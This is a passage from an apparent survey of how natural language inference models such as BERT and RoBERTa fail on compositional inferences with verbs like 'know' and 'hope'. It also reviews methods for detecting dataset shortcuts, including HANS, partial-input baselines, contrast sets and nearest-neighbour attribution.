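"Remember" would still appear with many other clauses, so a network could learn the verb equally well in every case. The experimenter would rotate the clauses among the four groups across runs, so that no group had easier sentences. The experimenter would also need to record the probability of each label, since a network could become much less confident without changing its answer.

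If the clause made no difference to the network's confidence, that would favour the verb rule. If confidence fell, the last two rows would help explain why. A network that has trouble recognising "remember" in unfamiliar surroundings should be least confident about clauses that never appeared in training under any verb. A network that relies on memorised training pairs should be least confident about clauses that appeared only with "hope" and similar verbs, because the most similar training premises are labelled non-entailment.

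## Later tests on unseen combinations

The 2021 experiment tested an LSTM and BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two original versions. For SETI, Fu and Frank tested six larger pretrained models on the same kind of composite, with the same two labels and four cells. Some models avoided the failure.

SETI has three tasks. The first repeats the 2021 design, training a model on basic inferences alone and testing it on composites. The second trains on some composites and tests on others. In the third, the model is trained on one basic inference separately and on the other only inside composites. Each task has an easier and a harder setting. In the second task, the settings differ in whether the cells in the test also occur in training.

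### Two models that pass the 2021 test

After training on the basic inferences alone, RoBERTa and ALBERT get nearly all the composite ones right. If the four cells are equally common, a model that answers from the verb alone can't score above 75%, so these two must be using more than the verb.

The basic inferences do not determine the label of the failing cell, which limits what the 2021 result can show. BERT-base and the LSTM gave the cell the verb's label, but RoBERTa and ALBERT labeled it correctly, so that kind of training does not always produce the shortcut.

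It isn't clear what made the difference. ALBERT reuses the same layer, which might favour working in steps, but RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT. RoBERTa trained on much more text, and the versions in SETI are larger than BERT-base, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training data from that of model size.

High scores also do not prove that a model chains the two inferences internally. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) points out that a model can succeed on held-out recombinations without representing the parts and using them to produce its answer. The protocol therefore adds interventions on the internal states of the small language model T5-small. SETI has only output labels, and a model could get those right by adding a verb cue to an embedded cue and applying a high enough threshold.

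### What a score of 50% can hide

In the harder setting of the second task, the training composites pair either a veridical verb with an embedded inference that holds or a non-veridical verb with one that fails. The test uses the other two combinations, where the correct label is always non-entailment. All six models fall to 50%.

In training, the verb's label and the embedded label always agree, so four fixed strategies fit the data perfectly. They differ only on the test:

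| Strategy | Veridical verb, embedded inference fails | Non-veridical verb, embedded inference holds | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment only if both steps hold | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Verb only | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Embedded inference only | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Entailment if either step holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column assumes equal numbers of pairs in the two cells.)

A score of 50% could therefore mean that a model is guessing, or that it gets one cell entirely wrong and the other entirely right. A model that mixes the two cues also scores 50%, as long as the mix is the same in both cells. For example, if the verb decides the answer for 90% of the pairs in each cell and the embedded inference decides the rest, the model scores 10% in the first cell and 90% in the second, which averages to 50%. This may be why six different models all get the same score.

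Fu and Frank report only the combined accuracy, but separate scores for the two cells would settle the matter. Their appendix lists the verbs, the models and the balance of the data, but doesn't break down the accuracy by cell.

The test is also weak evidence against the models, because it has the same form as Dasgupta and colleagues' cue-conflict condition, where the answers show only which cue a model prefers. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) defines a compositional test as one where the model has seen both the parts and the rules for composing them during training. By that definition, the harder setting requires more than recombination, since the model has to supply two of the four label rules itself.

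RoBERTa gets only 50% here, though it nearly solves the first task, where it trains on no composites. The likely reason for the difference is that the basic inferences in the first task require a model to learn both steps. In this setting the two cues always agree, so a model can use either one and doesn't need to learn the other. RoBERTa's general training on English doesn't make up for this.

### Repair with a few examples

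Fu and Frank then showed the models one, two or four examples of the missing knowledge, and accuracy rose sharply. In *Understanding and Improving the Compositional Generalization Abilities of LLMs in Reasoning*, Fu also concludes from SETI that models can handle new composites if they know how the parts combine, and that a minimal set of examples can supply that knowledge.

The table of strategies suggests why so few composite examples are needed. One composite with "know" and a failed embedded inference contradicts "verb only" and the either-step rule. One with "hope" and a valid embedded inference contradicts "embedded inference only". Only one of the four strategies is consistent with both examples.

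The improvement on other composites shows that the network does more than memorise the two examples. But this is not good evidence of chaining, because in a model that adds two cues, the examples may simply raise the threshold for answering entailment.

That explanation is possible only because AND is a simple function. With three labels, the rule for composites is more complex, and no single threshold can reproduce it.

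### Holding out each of nine combinations

Fu and Frank (2024), in *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI*, kept entailment, neutral and contradiction as separate labels. They used 21 verbs that take an infinitive. Eight are positive, such as "manage", and imply that the action happened. Eight are neutral, such as "try" and "hope". The other five are negative, such as "fail" and "refuse", and imply that the action didn't happen. Combining each verb with 2,130 embedded inferences from SICK gives 44,730 composites, such as the premise "A man tries to catch his dog" with the hypothesis "A man catches his pet".

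A positive verb keeps the embedded label, a neutral verb makes the composite label neutral, and a negative verb swaps entailment and contradiction. If positive and entailment are written as +1, neutral as 0, and negative and contradiction as −1, the composite label is the product of the two numbers.

The rule for negative verbs is logically doubtful. Fu and Frank label "A man fails to catch his dog" and "A man catches his pet" as a contradiction, but he may have caught his cat. Changing contradiction to entailment is similarly doubtful, because it works reliably only if the hypothesis is the exact negation of the clause. In a check of 200 samples, two trained annotators agreed with the official labels more than 90% of the time, so readers may interpret these sentences as the rule requires, but "neutral" is still a defensible answer to the dog and pet example.

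For the test, Fu and Frank trained RoBERTa-Large on eight of the nine combinations and tested it on the ninth, then repeated this for each combination. The model also learned to label the basic inferences, using separate final layers for them. Its accuracies on the held-out combinations, in percent and averaged over three runs, were as follows, with the correct label in brackets:

| Verb | Embedded entailment | Embedded neutral | Embedded contradiction |
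|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 19.5 (entailment) | 73.9 (neutral) | 13.9 (contradiction) |
| neutral | 100 (neutral) | 100 (neutral) | 57.2 (neutral) |
| negative | 14.0 (contradiction) | 26.5 (neutral) | 15.0 (entailment) |

The average is 46.67%. This is above chance (33.3%) but below the 55.6% that a program would average by always outputting "neutral", which is the right label for five of the nine cells.

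Mistakes on the basic inferences explain almost none of RoBERTa's errors on composites. It labels both basic inferences correctly for 98.5% of the test composites, yet it gets only 46.8% of those composites right. By contrast, about nine in ten of the annotators' errors on composites came from misjudging one of the basic inferences.

Fu and Frank define a shortcut as a correct answer to a composite when the model has got a basic inference wrong. They find shortcuts in only 0.62% of cases and conclude that they are scarce. But their definition excludes the kind found in 2021, where BERT had learned both steps and still gave the composite the verb's label. Such cases would fall under their "no generalization" category, which makes up 52.4% of the test.

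The 2021 shortcut doesn't appear here. A network that gave each composite the verb's own label would get the top left cell right, since "manage" goes with entailment, and would fail the cell beside it. But RoBERTa scores 19.5% in the first and 73.9% in the second. The separate final layers may explain the change. The layer that labels composites never trains on basic inferences, so it can't learn to copy their labels directly. If it relies on resemblance, it must be to other composites.

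### Counting the neighbours

The design makes that idea easy to test roughly. Each held-out combination has four neighbours in training, two with the same kind of verb and two with the same embedded label. If the network labels new composites by resemblance, it should do badly when none of the neighbours has the right label. Fu and Frank don't make this count, but their rules contain everything it needs:

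| Held-out combination (verb, embedded label) | Correct label | Labels of the four neighbours | Votes for the correct label | RoBERTa's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, contradiction | contradiction | 2 entailment, 2 neutral | 0 | 13.9 |
| negative, entailment | contradiction | 2 entailment, 2 neutral | 0 | 14.0 |
| negative, contradiction | entailment | 2 contradiction, 2 neutral | 0 | 15.0 |
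| positive, entailment | entailment | 2 contradiction, 2 neutral | 0 | 19.5 |
| negative, neutral | neutral | 2 neutral, 1 entailment, 1 contradiction | 2 | 26.5 |
| neutral, contradiction | neutral | 2 neutral, 1 entailment, 1 contradiction | 2 | 57.2 |
| positive, neutral | neutral | 2 neutral, 1 entailment, 1 contradiction | 2 | 73.9 |
| neutral, entailment | neutral | 2 neutral, 1 entailment, 1 contradiction | 2 | 100 |
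| neutral, neutral | neutral | 4 neutral | 4 | 100 |

The four combinations with no votes for the right label have the four lowest accuracies, all well below chance. There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine combinations, so this would happen less than 1% of the time if the votes were unrelated to accuracy.

These four cells are the corners of the earlier table, and their labels follow an exclusive-or pattern. The label is entailment when the two signs match and contradiction when they differ. As in Roadknight and colleagues' exclusive-or example, any three corners are misleading about the fourth. If you hold out positive verbs with embedded entailments, every remaining case with a positive verb or an embedded entailment is labeled contradiction, but the correct label for the held-out cases is entailment.

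However, a simpler explanation is a bias towards "neutral", which would make a network fail in the same four cells without comparing anything with its neighbours. Every cell with no votes has a correct label of entailment or contradiction, and those labels are much rarer than neutral. The full set contains 9,426 entailments, 26,049 neutral pairs and 9,255 contradictions, a ratio closer to 1:3:1 than to the 1:2:1 that Fu and Frank give as a rough figure. Holding out a corner makes the correct label rarer still. Of the eight combinations left for training, five are neutral, two have the opposite label and only one has the correct label.

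Accuracy can't show whether the errors come from a bias towards the common label or from resemblance to training examples, but the wrong labels could. RoBERTa gets about 80% of pairs wrong when a positive verb is combined with an embedded entailment. If it is biased towards the common label, nearly all of these errors should be "neutral". If it relies on resemblance, a substantial share should be "contradiction", even though contradictions are rare in training, because the similar training examples are split evenly between neutral and contradiction. Positive verbs with embedded contradictions offer a second test, where "entailment" errors would point to resemblance. Combinations with negative verbs are less useful because a "neutral" answer there might reflect sound reasoning.

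Another test could change the training data. For positive verbs with entailment, three of the five neutral combinations aren't neighbours, because they share neither the kind of verb nor the embedded label. Removing those three would leave only two neutral combinations without changing the neighbours' vote. If accuracy on positive verbs with entailment then rose sharply, the bias towards "neutral" would be the better explanation. If the model kept answering "contradiction", that would favour resemblance.

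Neither account explains the whole table. Both predict "neutral" for negative verbs with a neutral embedded inference, yet RoBERTa gets only 26.5% there, compared with 73.9% for positive verbs. Some of those official labels may be wrong. "A man catches his pet" is neutral with respect to "A man catches his dog", but if he failed to catch any pet, then he didn't catch his dog, so the composite should be labeled a contradiction. The errors would have to be checked individually to find out how many are of this kind.

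### Made-up words, rehearsal and a larger model

Pretraining data may include some of the SICK sentences, and it certainly includes their words. Fu and Frank therefore replaced the verbs with invented ones, such as "blicke" for "manage", and did the same for 438 pairs of related words, so that "dog" and "pet" became "ozf" and "yqj". The labels stayed the same, so the model had to learn the meanings of the invented words from the training data.

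On this smaller set of sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out composites was 46.15% with the real words and 39.34% with the invented ones. It got both basic inferences right in 92.92% of cases with the real words and 81.37% with the invented ones, so composite accuracy was about half as high in both versions. Familiar words help RoBERTa learn the basic inferences, but there is little sign that they help it combine those inferences.

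Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When RoBERTa was trained on the verbs first and the embedded inferences afterwards, its accuracy on the verbs fell from 100% to 80.72%, and its accuracy on held-out composites was 39.40%. Replaying a small store of earlier examples brought accuracy on the verbs back to 99.89%, but raised accuracy on the composites only to 44.89%, slightly below the score from ordinary training.

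Training on more composites doesn't help much either if they leave out the held-out combination. An extra stage of training on such composites, in random order, raised the average from 46.67% to 48.64%. In SETI, by contrast, a handful of examples made a large difference because they came from the missing combinations.

Fu and Frank also tried Llama-2-7B, which has about twenty times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large. It averaged 49.51%, an improvement of less than three points and still below the 55.6% from always answering "neutral". They don't give its scores for each combination, so it may or may not fail in the same corners. (Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Fu and Frank trained it as a classifier, so the result says little about how current generative models would do.)

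### Familiar words in unfamiliar positions

BERT can learn a rule like exclusive-or from a limited set of combinations with the right training data. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues tested this a year before the veridicality experiment, in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (2020), using quantifiers such as "some" and "no". "Some puppies ran" entails "Some dogs ran", because "some" lets you replace a word with a more general one. "No" lets you replace a word with a more specific one, so "No cats ran" entails "No small cats ran". The label depends on whether the replacement goes in the direction the quantifier allows.

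The smallest training set paired one quantifier with every type of replacement, and every quantifier with one type of replacement. The test used the remaining combinations. BERT scored about 75%, while an LSTM and an LSTM variant that follows the sentence's grammatical structure both scored close to 50%, or chance. After Yanaka and colleagues added one more quantifier of each direction with every type of replacement, BERT reached 100%.

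The two tests hold out different things, so BERT's result is not directly comparable to RoBERTa's on the nine combinations, though it looks much better. The quantifier training data include both directions of quantifier with both directions of replacement, and only particular pairings of words and phrases are new in the test. Fu and Frank remove every example of one combination of labels from training. BERT's success therefore shows that it can extend a pattern to new words after training on the whole pattern.

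Even that ability was fragile. Yanaka and colleagues added an adverb to the start of both sentences, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran" and "Slowly, several dogs ran". The accuracy of all three networks fell significantly, although the adverb doesn't change the label and all the words had appeared in training. Accuracy fell further as the sentence structure became less like that of the training sentences, for example when the replacement was in the object ("Some tiger touched several small dogs"). Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to classify a pair by how its sentences begin.

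This supports the idea that the embedded cue is weaker in composites than in training. If even "Slowly" makes an inference harder to recognise, "Someone knows that" probably does too.

Yanaka and colleagues also varied how many clauses the sentences contained. Depth 1 has no embedded clause ("Some dogs ran"), depth 2 has one ("Some animals which chased some dogs ran"), and so on. BERT's accuracies, in percent, were:

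| Depths in training | Test: depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 44.1 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 100 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.9 | 53.5 |
| 2 only | 36.4 | 100 | 47.6 | 61.7 | 42.6 |
| 3 only | 49.6 | 49.8 | 100 | 49.7 | 50.0 |

When trained on two or more depths, BERT does fairly well one level beyond its deepest training examples, but drops to about chance at greater depths. Its results one level deeper have a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs. Adding MultiNLI to the training data weakened this generalization, lowering the score at depth 3 from 75.2% to 67.8% for the network trained on depths 1 and 2.

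The last row is the most surprising. A network that labels every depth 3 pair correctly performs at chance on "Some dogs ran" and "Some animals ran", although its training sentences contain longer versions of the same inference and a person would find the short pair easier.

Some scores fall below chance when the models are trained only on depth 2. On depth 1, BERT gets 36.4% and the LSTM 25.3%. The two labels are equally common in these tests, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The LSTM's score has a standard deviation of 9.3 points over five runs, so it is too low to come from guessing. The LSTM must be applying some cue that works for sentences with one embedded clause but usually gives the wrong answer for sentences with none. Yanaka and colleagues don't identify the cue.

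## Detecting shortcuts by changing the test or the training data

You can identify an unknown cue by guessing what it is and writing test pairs for which it gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this for three cues that depend on the words the two sentences share, using a test set they called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

### Test sets built against a named heuristic

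| Heuristic | Answer entailment if the hypothesis is… | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

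Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these heuristics because they work well on the training data. In MultiNLI, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (as in "I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation.

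HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 pairs each. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs it gets right and five produce pairs it gets wrong, so a model that follows the heuristic should score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. BERT comes close to this after training on MultiNLI:

| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right (%) | Where it is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
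| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

The same network scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they scored about the same whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%).

A low score doesn't show which heuristic a model uses, because every hypothesis in HANS is made of words from its premise. A model that uses only lexical overlap therefore fails all three tests. The averages also hide large differences. BERT scored 39% on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

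Two of the templates test whether a verb implies that the clause after it is true. BERT scored 99% on pairs like "The president remembered that the actors performed" and "The actors performed", and 22% when the verb was one like "said", which doesn't imply that the clause is true. The verb therefore had some effect on BERT's answers, but BERT usually answered entailment for both kinds of verb.

These figures come from one trained network, so another training run may give different results. The 100 versions of BERT in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* did about equally well on ordinary MultiNLI pairs but varied widely on HANS. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, from 0% to 66% on subject–object swaps, and from 2% to 42% on the "said that" pairs. Researchers who trained BERT only once could have concluded either that it ignores word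 order or that it usually detects subject–object swaps.

### Baselines that see only part of the pair

HANS can detect only heuristics that someone has thought of, whereas a partial-input baseline just requires a guess about which part of the input predicts the label. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure, which is to delete all but one part of the input from the training and test sets, train a new model on what remains, and test it. If the model is more accurate than always guessing the most common label, that part predicts the label by itself.

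In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of them, it beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. It scored 69% on SNLI, compared with 34% for the baseline, and 55% on MultiNLI, compared with 35%. On SICK, both scored 57%.

The clues in SNLI and MultiNLI come from how people wrote the hypotheses. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that crowdworkers often produced a contradiction by adding a word like "nobody" or "never", or by saying that someone in an action photo was sleeping. For neutral hypotheses, they often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick".

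A hypothesis-only check would miss the verb shortcut. In the SICK version of Yanaka and colleagues' training data, each clause appears as a hypothesis under all 30 verbs, 15 times with the label entailment and 15 times without. The hypothesis therefore carries no information about the label of a verb inference, whereas the premise contains the verb and settles it. The best possible scores are:

| Training pairs | Hypothesis only (%) | Premise only (%) |
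|---|---|---|
| 30,000 verb inferences | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 embedded inferences | 50 to 100 | 50 to 100 |
| All 31,000 | at most 51.6 | at least 98.4 |

Feng and colleagues built an extreme case of the same problem. They copied every SNLI pair three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset, but a model that uses the premise can get every pair right. In the verb inferences, "remembered that" in the premise works almost like one of these labels.

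The premise-only check also weakens one of the 2021 controls. Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on nine tenths of the composites, and it scored 100% on the rest, which seemed to show that composites are easy to learn. But each clause has the same hypothesis under all 30 verbs, and about 27 of its 30 composites were in the training set. A network could learn which clauses go with an entailed hypothesis and combine that with the verb, without using the hypothesis itself. A premise-only baseline might also have scored close to 100%.

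Checking the premise and hypothesis separately still isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. In another dataset, Feng and colleagues put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. A model that sees both parts can use the code words to get every example right.

Something similar happens in real data. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. For example, adding "camera" corrected the model's answer for "The young boy is crying" from entailment to contradiction. Similar training pairs described children smiling at a camera.

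### Changing one part of a pair

A high score from a partial-input baseline shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model trained on whole pairs may not use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on SNLI pairs that simple models had labelled correctly, most likely from clues in the hypothesis. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer, which would now be wrong.

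RoBERTa scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, so it clearly used the premise. It scored only 42% on the sixth, changing neutral to entailment.

Writing such pairs by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) instead replaced the premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so they counted how often a model changed its answer on pairs it had originally labelled entailment or contradiction. Models trained on RTE, a small two-label dataset, changed their answers at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often gave the same answer even after the premise it should have depended on was replaced.

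The method fails if the random sentences are related. When Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 swapped pairs from SNLI, they found that neutral was the right label for only 70%, because two captions about "a man" and "a person" seem to describe the same individual. A model that relies on word overlap can also do very well, since random sentences share few words.

Swapping the hypothesis exposes the verb shortcut more clearly than swapping the premise. If you give a composite a random new premise, the new verb is non-veridical half the time, so a "verb only" model changes its answer from entailment in about half the cases and appears to compare the two sentences to some extent. If you swap the hypothesis instead, its answer never changes. The composite about the cat and the muddy boy already resembles a pair with a swapped hypothesis, which is why the failing cell is so informative.

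Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that dataset creators also write small edits of their test items, usually ones that change the label. They did this for ten datasets, and accuracy was up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. They also propose a stricter score, contrast consistency, which counts a group of related items as correct only if the model gets every one right.

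The four premises about Jo ("knows" or "hopes", combined with "Ann and Bob" or "Ann or Bob") make a natural group of this kind. "Verb only" gets three of the four right, but its contrast consistency is 0%. Coin flips would get all four right one time in 16.

The edits have to cover both steps. If you changed only "knows" to "hopes" in the sentence about Ann and Bob, "verb only" would get both versions right. As Gardner and colleagues point out, contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near a given example but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

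### Removing one ingredient from training

You can also keep the test the same and change the training data. If a model trained without the examples needed to learn one step does just as well on the test, either it wasn't using that step or it learned the step elsewhere. The second possibility is hard to rule out for a pretrained network, as with Yanaka and colleagues' attempt to remove the embedded inferences.

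Removal is more informative when it turns success into failure. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, and BERT then scored almost 100% on HANS. To find out whether it had only memorised the templates, they repeated the training with six of the 30 templates left out at a time. The results for passive sentences were striking:

| Passive pairs added to MultiNLI | Accuracy on entailed passives (%) | Accuracy on non-entailed passives (%) |
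|---|---|---|
| none, and no other HANS-style pairs | 100 | 0 |
| only non-entailed | 0 | (in training) |
| only entailed | (in training) | 0 |

After training on MultiNLI alone, BERT got all the entailed passives right, such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". When the training data also included non-entailed passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" with "The senators helped the managers", BERT got all the entailed ones wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to answer non-entailment whenever the premise is passive.

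This is the closest parallel in the HANS experiments to the 2021 result. The added pairs link a conspicuous feature of the premise to one label, and BERT then assigns that label to every new pair with the feature. The bottom row is weaker evidence, because BERT scored 0% on non-entailed passives before the additions.

BERT doesn't always do this. When McCoy and colleagues left one template of entailed sentences with "and" out of training but kept similar non-entailed ones, BERT still scored 100% on the missing template. Training included another "and" template labeled entailment ("The actor and the professor shouted" with "The professor shouted"), so "and" never became a reliable sign of non-entailment. The added pairs included no other passive template labeled entailment.

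Removing data can also create a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting every training pair that a hypothesis-only model gets right. They warned that if you delete the contradictions containing "no", "no" will appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn that pattern instead.

### Adding a few counterexamples

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) compared two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. BERT might not represent the necessary grammar, in which case it would have to learn each construction separately. Or it might represent the grammar but not have learned to use it, because MultiNLI so rarely requires it. In that case, training on a few counterexamples of one construction should improve performance on others too.

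They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped subject and object, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled each original and its swapped version as non-entailment. With 101 such pairs added to the training data, BERT scored 53% on HANS's own subject–object swaps. With 405, about 0.1% of the training data, it scored 100%. Going up to 1,215 made no consistent difference overall, but at that size the effect had spread to constructions that weren't in the added pairs:

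| Non-entailed HANS pairs | No added pairs (%) | 1,215 added pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 41 | 89 |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary | 2 | 50 |
| Passives | 1 | 13 |

Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already contained most of the information it needed but did not use it, though it may have lacked the information for passives. The composite examples that Yanaka and colleagues added to the training data provide weaker evidence of this kind, because the improvement extended only to other verbs in the same construction.

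Some of the improvement on these pairs may also come from BERT answering entailment less often, since it got worse on pairs with high word overlap where entailment was the right answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because answering entailment less often in general should have helped about as much with passives as with the other constructions, and BERT barely improved on passives.

### Checking a model's answers against one another

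The tests so far compare a model's answers with official labels. You can also compare the answers with one another by presenting three linked pairs (A to B, B to C, and A to C) and checking whether the answers are consistent. This requires no labels, and disputes over what "think" implies don't affect it, because it only checks whether each model interprets the verb consistently.

Whether a test can detect the verb shortcut depends on which logical rule it checks. "Verb only" never violates transitivity, because it accepts every composite with a veridical verb. Its mistakes occur when B does not entail C, and transitivity doesn't constrain whether A entails C in those cases.

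The check therefore has to use the stronger AND rule, which holds for Yanaka and colleagues' pairs but would wrongly fault a model on many ordinary sentences.

BERT would fail the stronger check. If its validation accuracies of 99.2% and 89.1% on the two steps hold in the failing cell, it gets both steps right for at least 88.3% of the pairs. It gets only 8.9% of the composites right, so its answers on the steps and the composite would conflict for at least 79% of the pairs.

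A model that always answers entailment, or always answers non-entailment, satisfies the AND rule perfectly, so consistency is informative only alongside accuracy on the separate steps.

### Automatic discovery

All these methods depend on someone suspecting a particular cue or part of the input. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads unlabelled training pairs and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair. Statistical tests then keep only the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 10.

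The remaining steps test whether a trained classifier uses each pattern. The system first checks whether the classifier still favours the label associated with the pattern on pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Another language model then rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the system measures how much the classifier's probabilities change.

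BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability BERT assigned to entailment by 15 percentage points on average, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability it assigned to contradiction by about 8 points. Here too, RoBERTa did not use some shortcuts that BERT used, and the three patterns that only BERT used were all associated with contradiction.

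The test did not show that either network used the pattern most strongly associated with a label, which pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this result is doubtful evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that passed the test. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect.

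As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the system on film reviews and found that BERT exploited none of the 13 patterns the system could test. The patterns were words like "brilliant" and "terrible", which are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. The control is less demanding than it looks, because an edit that removes "brilliant" but keeps the review positive usually has to add another positive word.

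Rebalancing the training data around the discovered patterns raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

The system would probably miss the verb shortcut if it had only the basic inferences. "The premise contains 'remembered that'" is easy to write as a program, but the next step needs pairs that match this pattern and are labeled non-entailment, and the training data contain none. Without such pairs, the shortcut is never wrong in training and looks just like a legitimate cue, so someone has to add them for the system to find it.

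Simpler audits cover less but take almost no effort. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) predicts SNLI and MultiNLI labels moderately better than chance using only six interpretable surface features.

### A checklist for a new dataset

The order below puts the cheapest checks first.

1. Train one model on the premises alone and another on the hypotheses alone, and compare each with the most common label. Do this on the data you will train on, since a balanced test set can hide the problem. If the sentences follow a template, test the variable parts of the template separately as well.
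2. List the ingredients of each inference and count how often every combination occurs in training, and with which label. Note the combinations that never occur.
3. Write down every simple rule that fits the training data and work out its accuracy in each cell of the test, as in the table of strategies for the composites. If two rules predict the same accuracies everywhere, add test pairs on which they disagree.
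4. Write those pairs by editing one ingredient at a time, and have people label a sample. Report accuracy for each cell, along with the share of groups in which the model gets every version right.
5. Train the model many times and report the range. Five runs are too few to rule out a sizeable minority of successes. Even if none of 20 runs succeeds, the Wilson formula allows a success rate of up to 16%.
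6. Test the separate steps, and compare the model's answer to each composite with its own answers to the steps.
7. If the model fails, add about 100, then 400, then 1,200 counterexamples of one kind. Test it on other kinds, and on pairs where its old answer was correct.
8. After adding or deleting any training data, go back to the first check, because the change may have created a new cue.

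## Detecting shortcuts by tracing predictions to training examples

Yanaka and colleagues attribute BERT's errors to the similarity between composites and training pairs, but they infer this from a pattern of accuracies. Training data attribution tests the explanation more directly by identifying which training pairs an answer depends on. One approach finds the training pairs whose internal vectors are closest to the test pair's. Another estimates how the answer would change if the network had been trained without a particular pair.

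### Nearest neighbours inside the network

BERT's final layer computes the label from the vector at the front marker, so two pairs with nearly the same vector get nearly the same output. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) stores this vector for every training pair. It rescales each entry to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training set, so that no entry dominates the distance. The distance *d* between two pairs is the sum of the squared differences between their rescaled entries.

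To predict a label, the method takes the *k* closest training pairs (16 or 64 in the experiments) and gives each a weight proportional to exp(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is the pair's distance from the input and *T* controls how quickly the weight falls. For example, with *T* = 1, three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first two are entailments and the third is not, the predicted probability of entailment is 0.91. You can compare this with the network's prediction.

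The nearest training examples can also reveal which features the network has learned to rely on. Rajani and colleagues trained BERT on 1,666 pairs from SNLI, and the model wrongly labelled this pair a contradiction: "A man wearing a white shirt and an orange shirt jumped into the air" and "A man's feet are not touching the ground". The nearest training pairs were all contradictions, and they had little to do with jumping but mentioned purple shorts, black boots and an orange cone. A separate method that scores the words of the test pair confirmed that the colour words mattered to the prediction.

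People had also edited these SNLI pairs to change their labels. After training on the edited pairs as well, BERT got the jumping example right, but it now tended to associate "not" in the hypothesis with contradiction. Its accuracy on entailments containing a negation fell by 10%. Rajani and colleagues found this new shortcut by looking at the neighbours of new errors.

When BERT was retrained without the 10% of training examples that appeared most often as neighbours, its accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when the same number were removed at random. This shows that frequent neighbours are useful to the network overall, but not that any particular prediction depends on its own neighbours, because the experiment removed the same examples for the whole test set.

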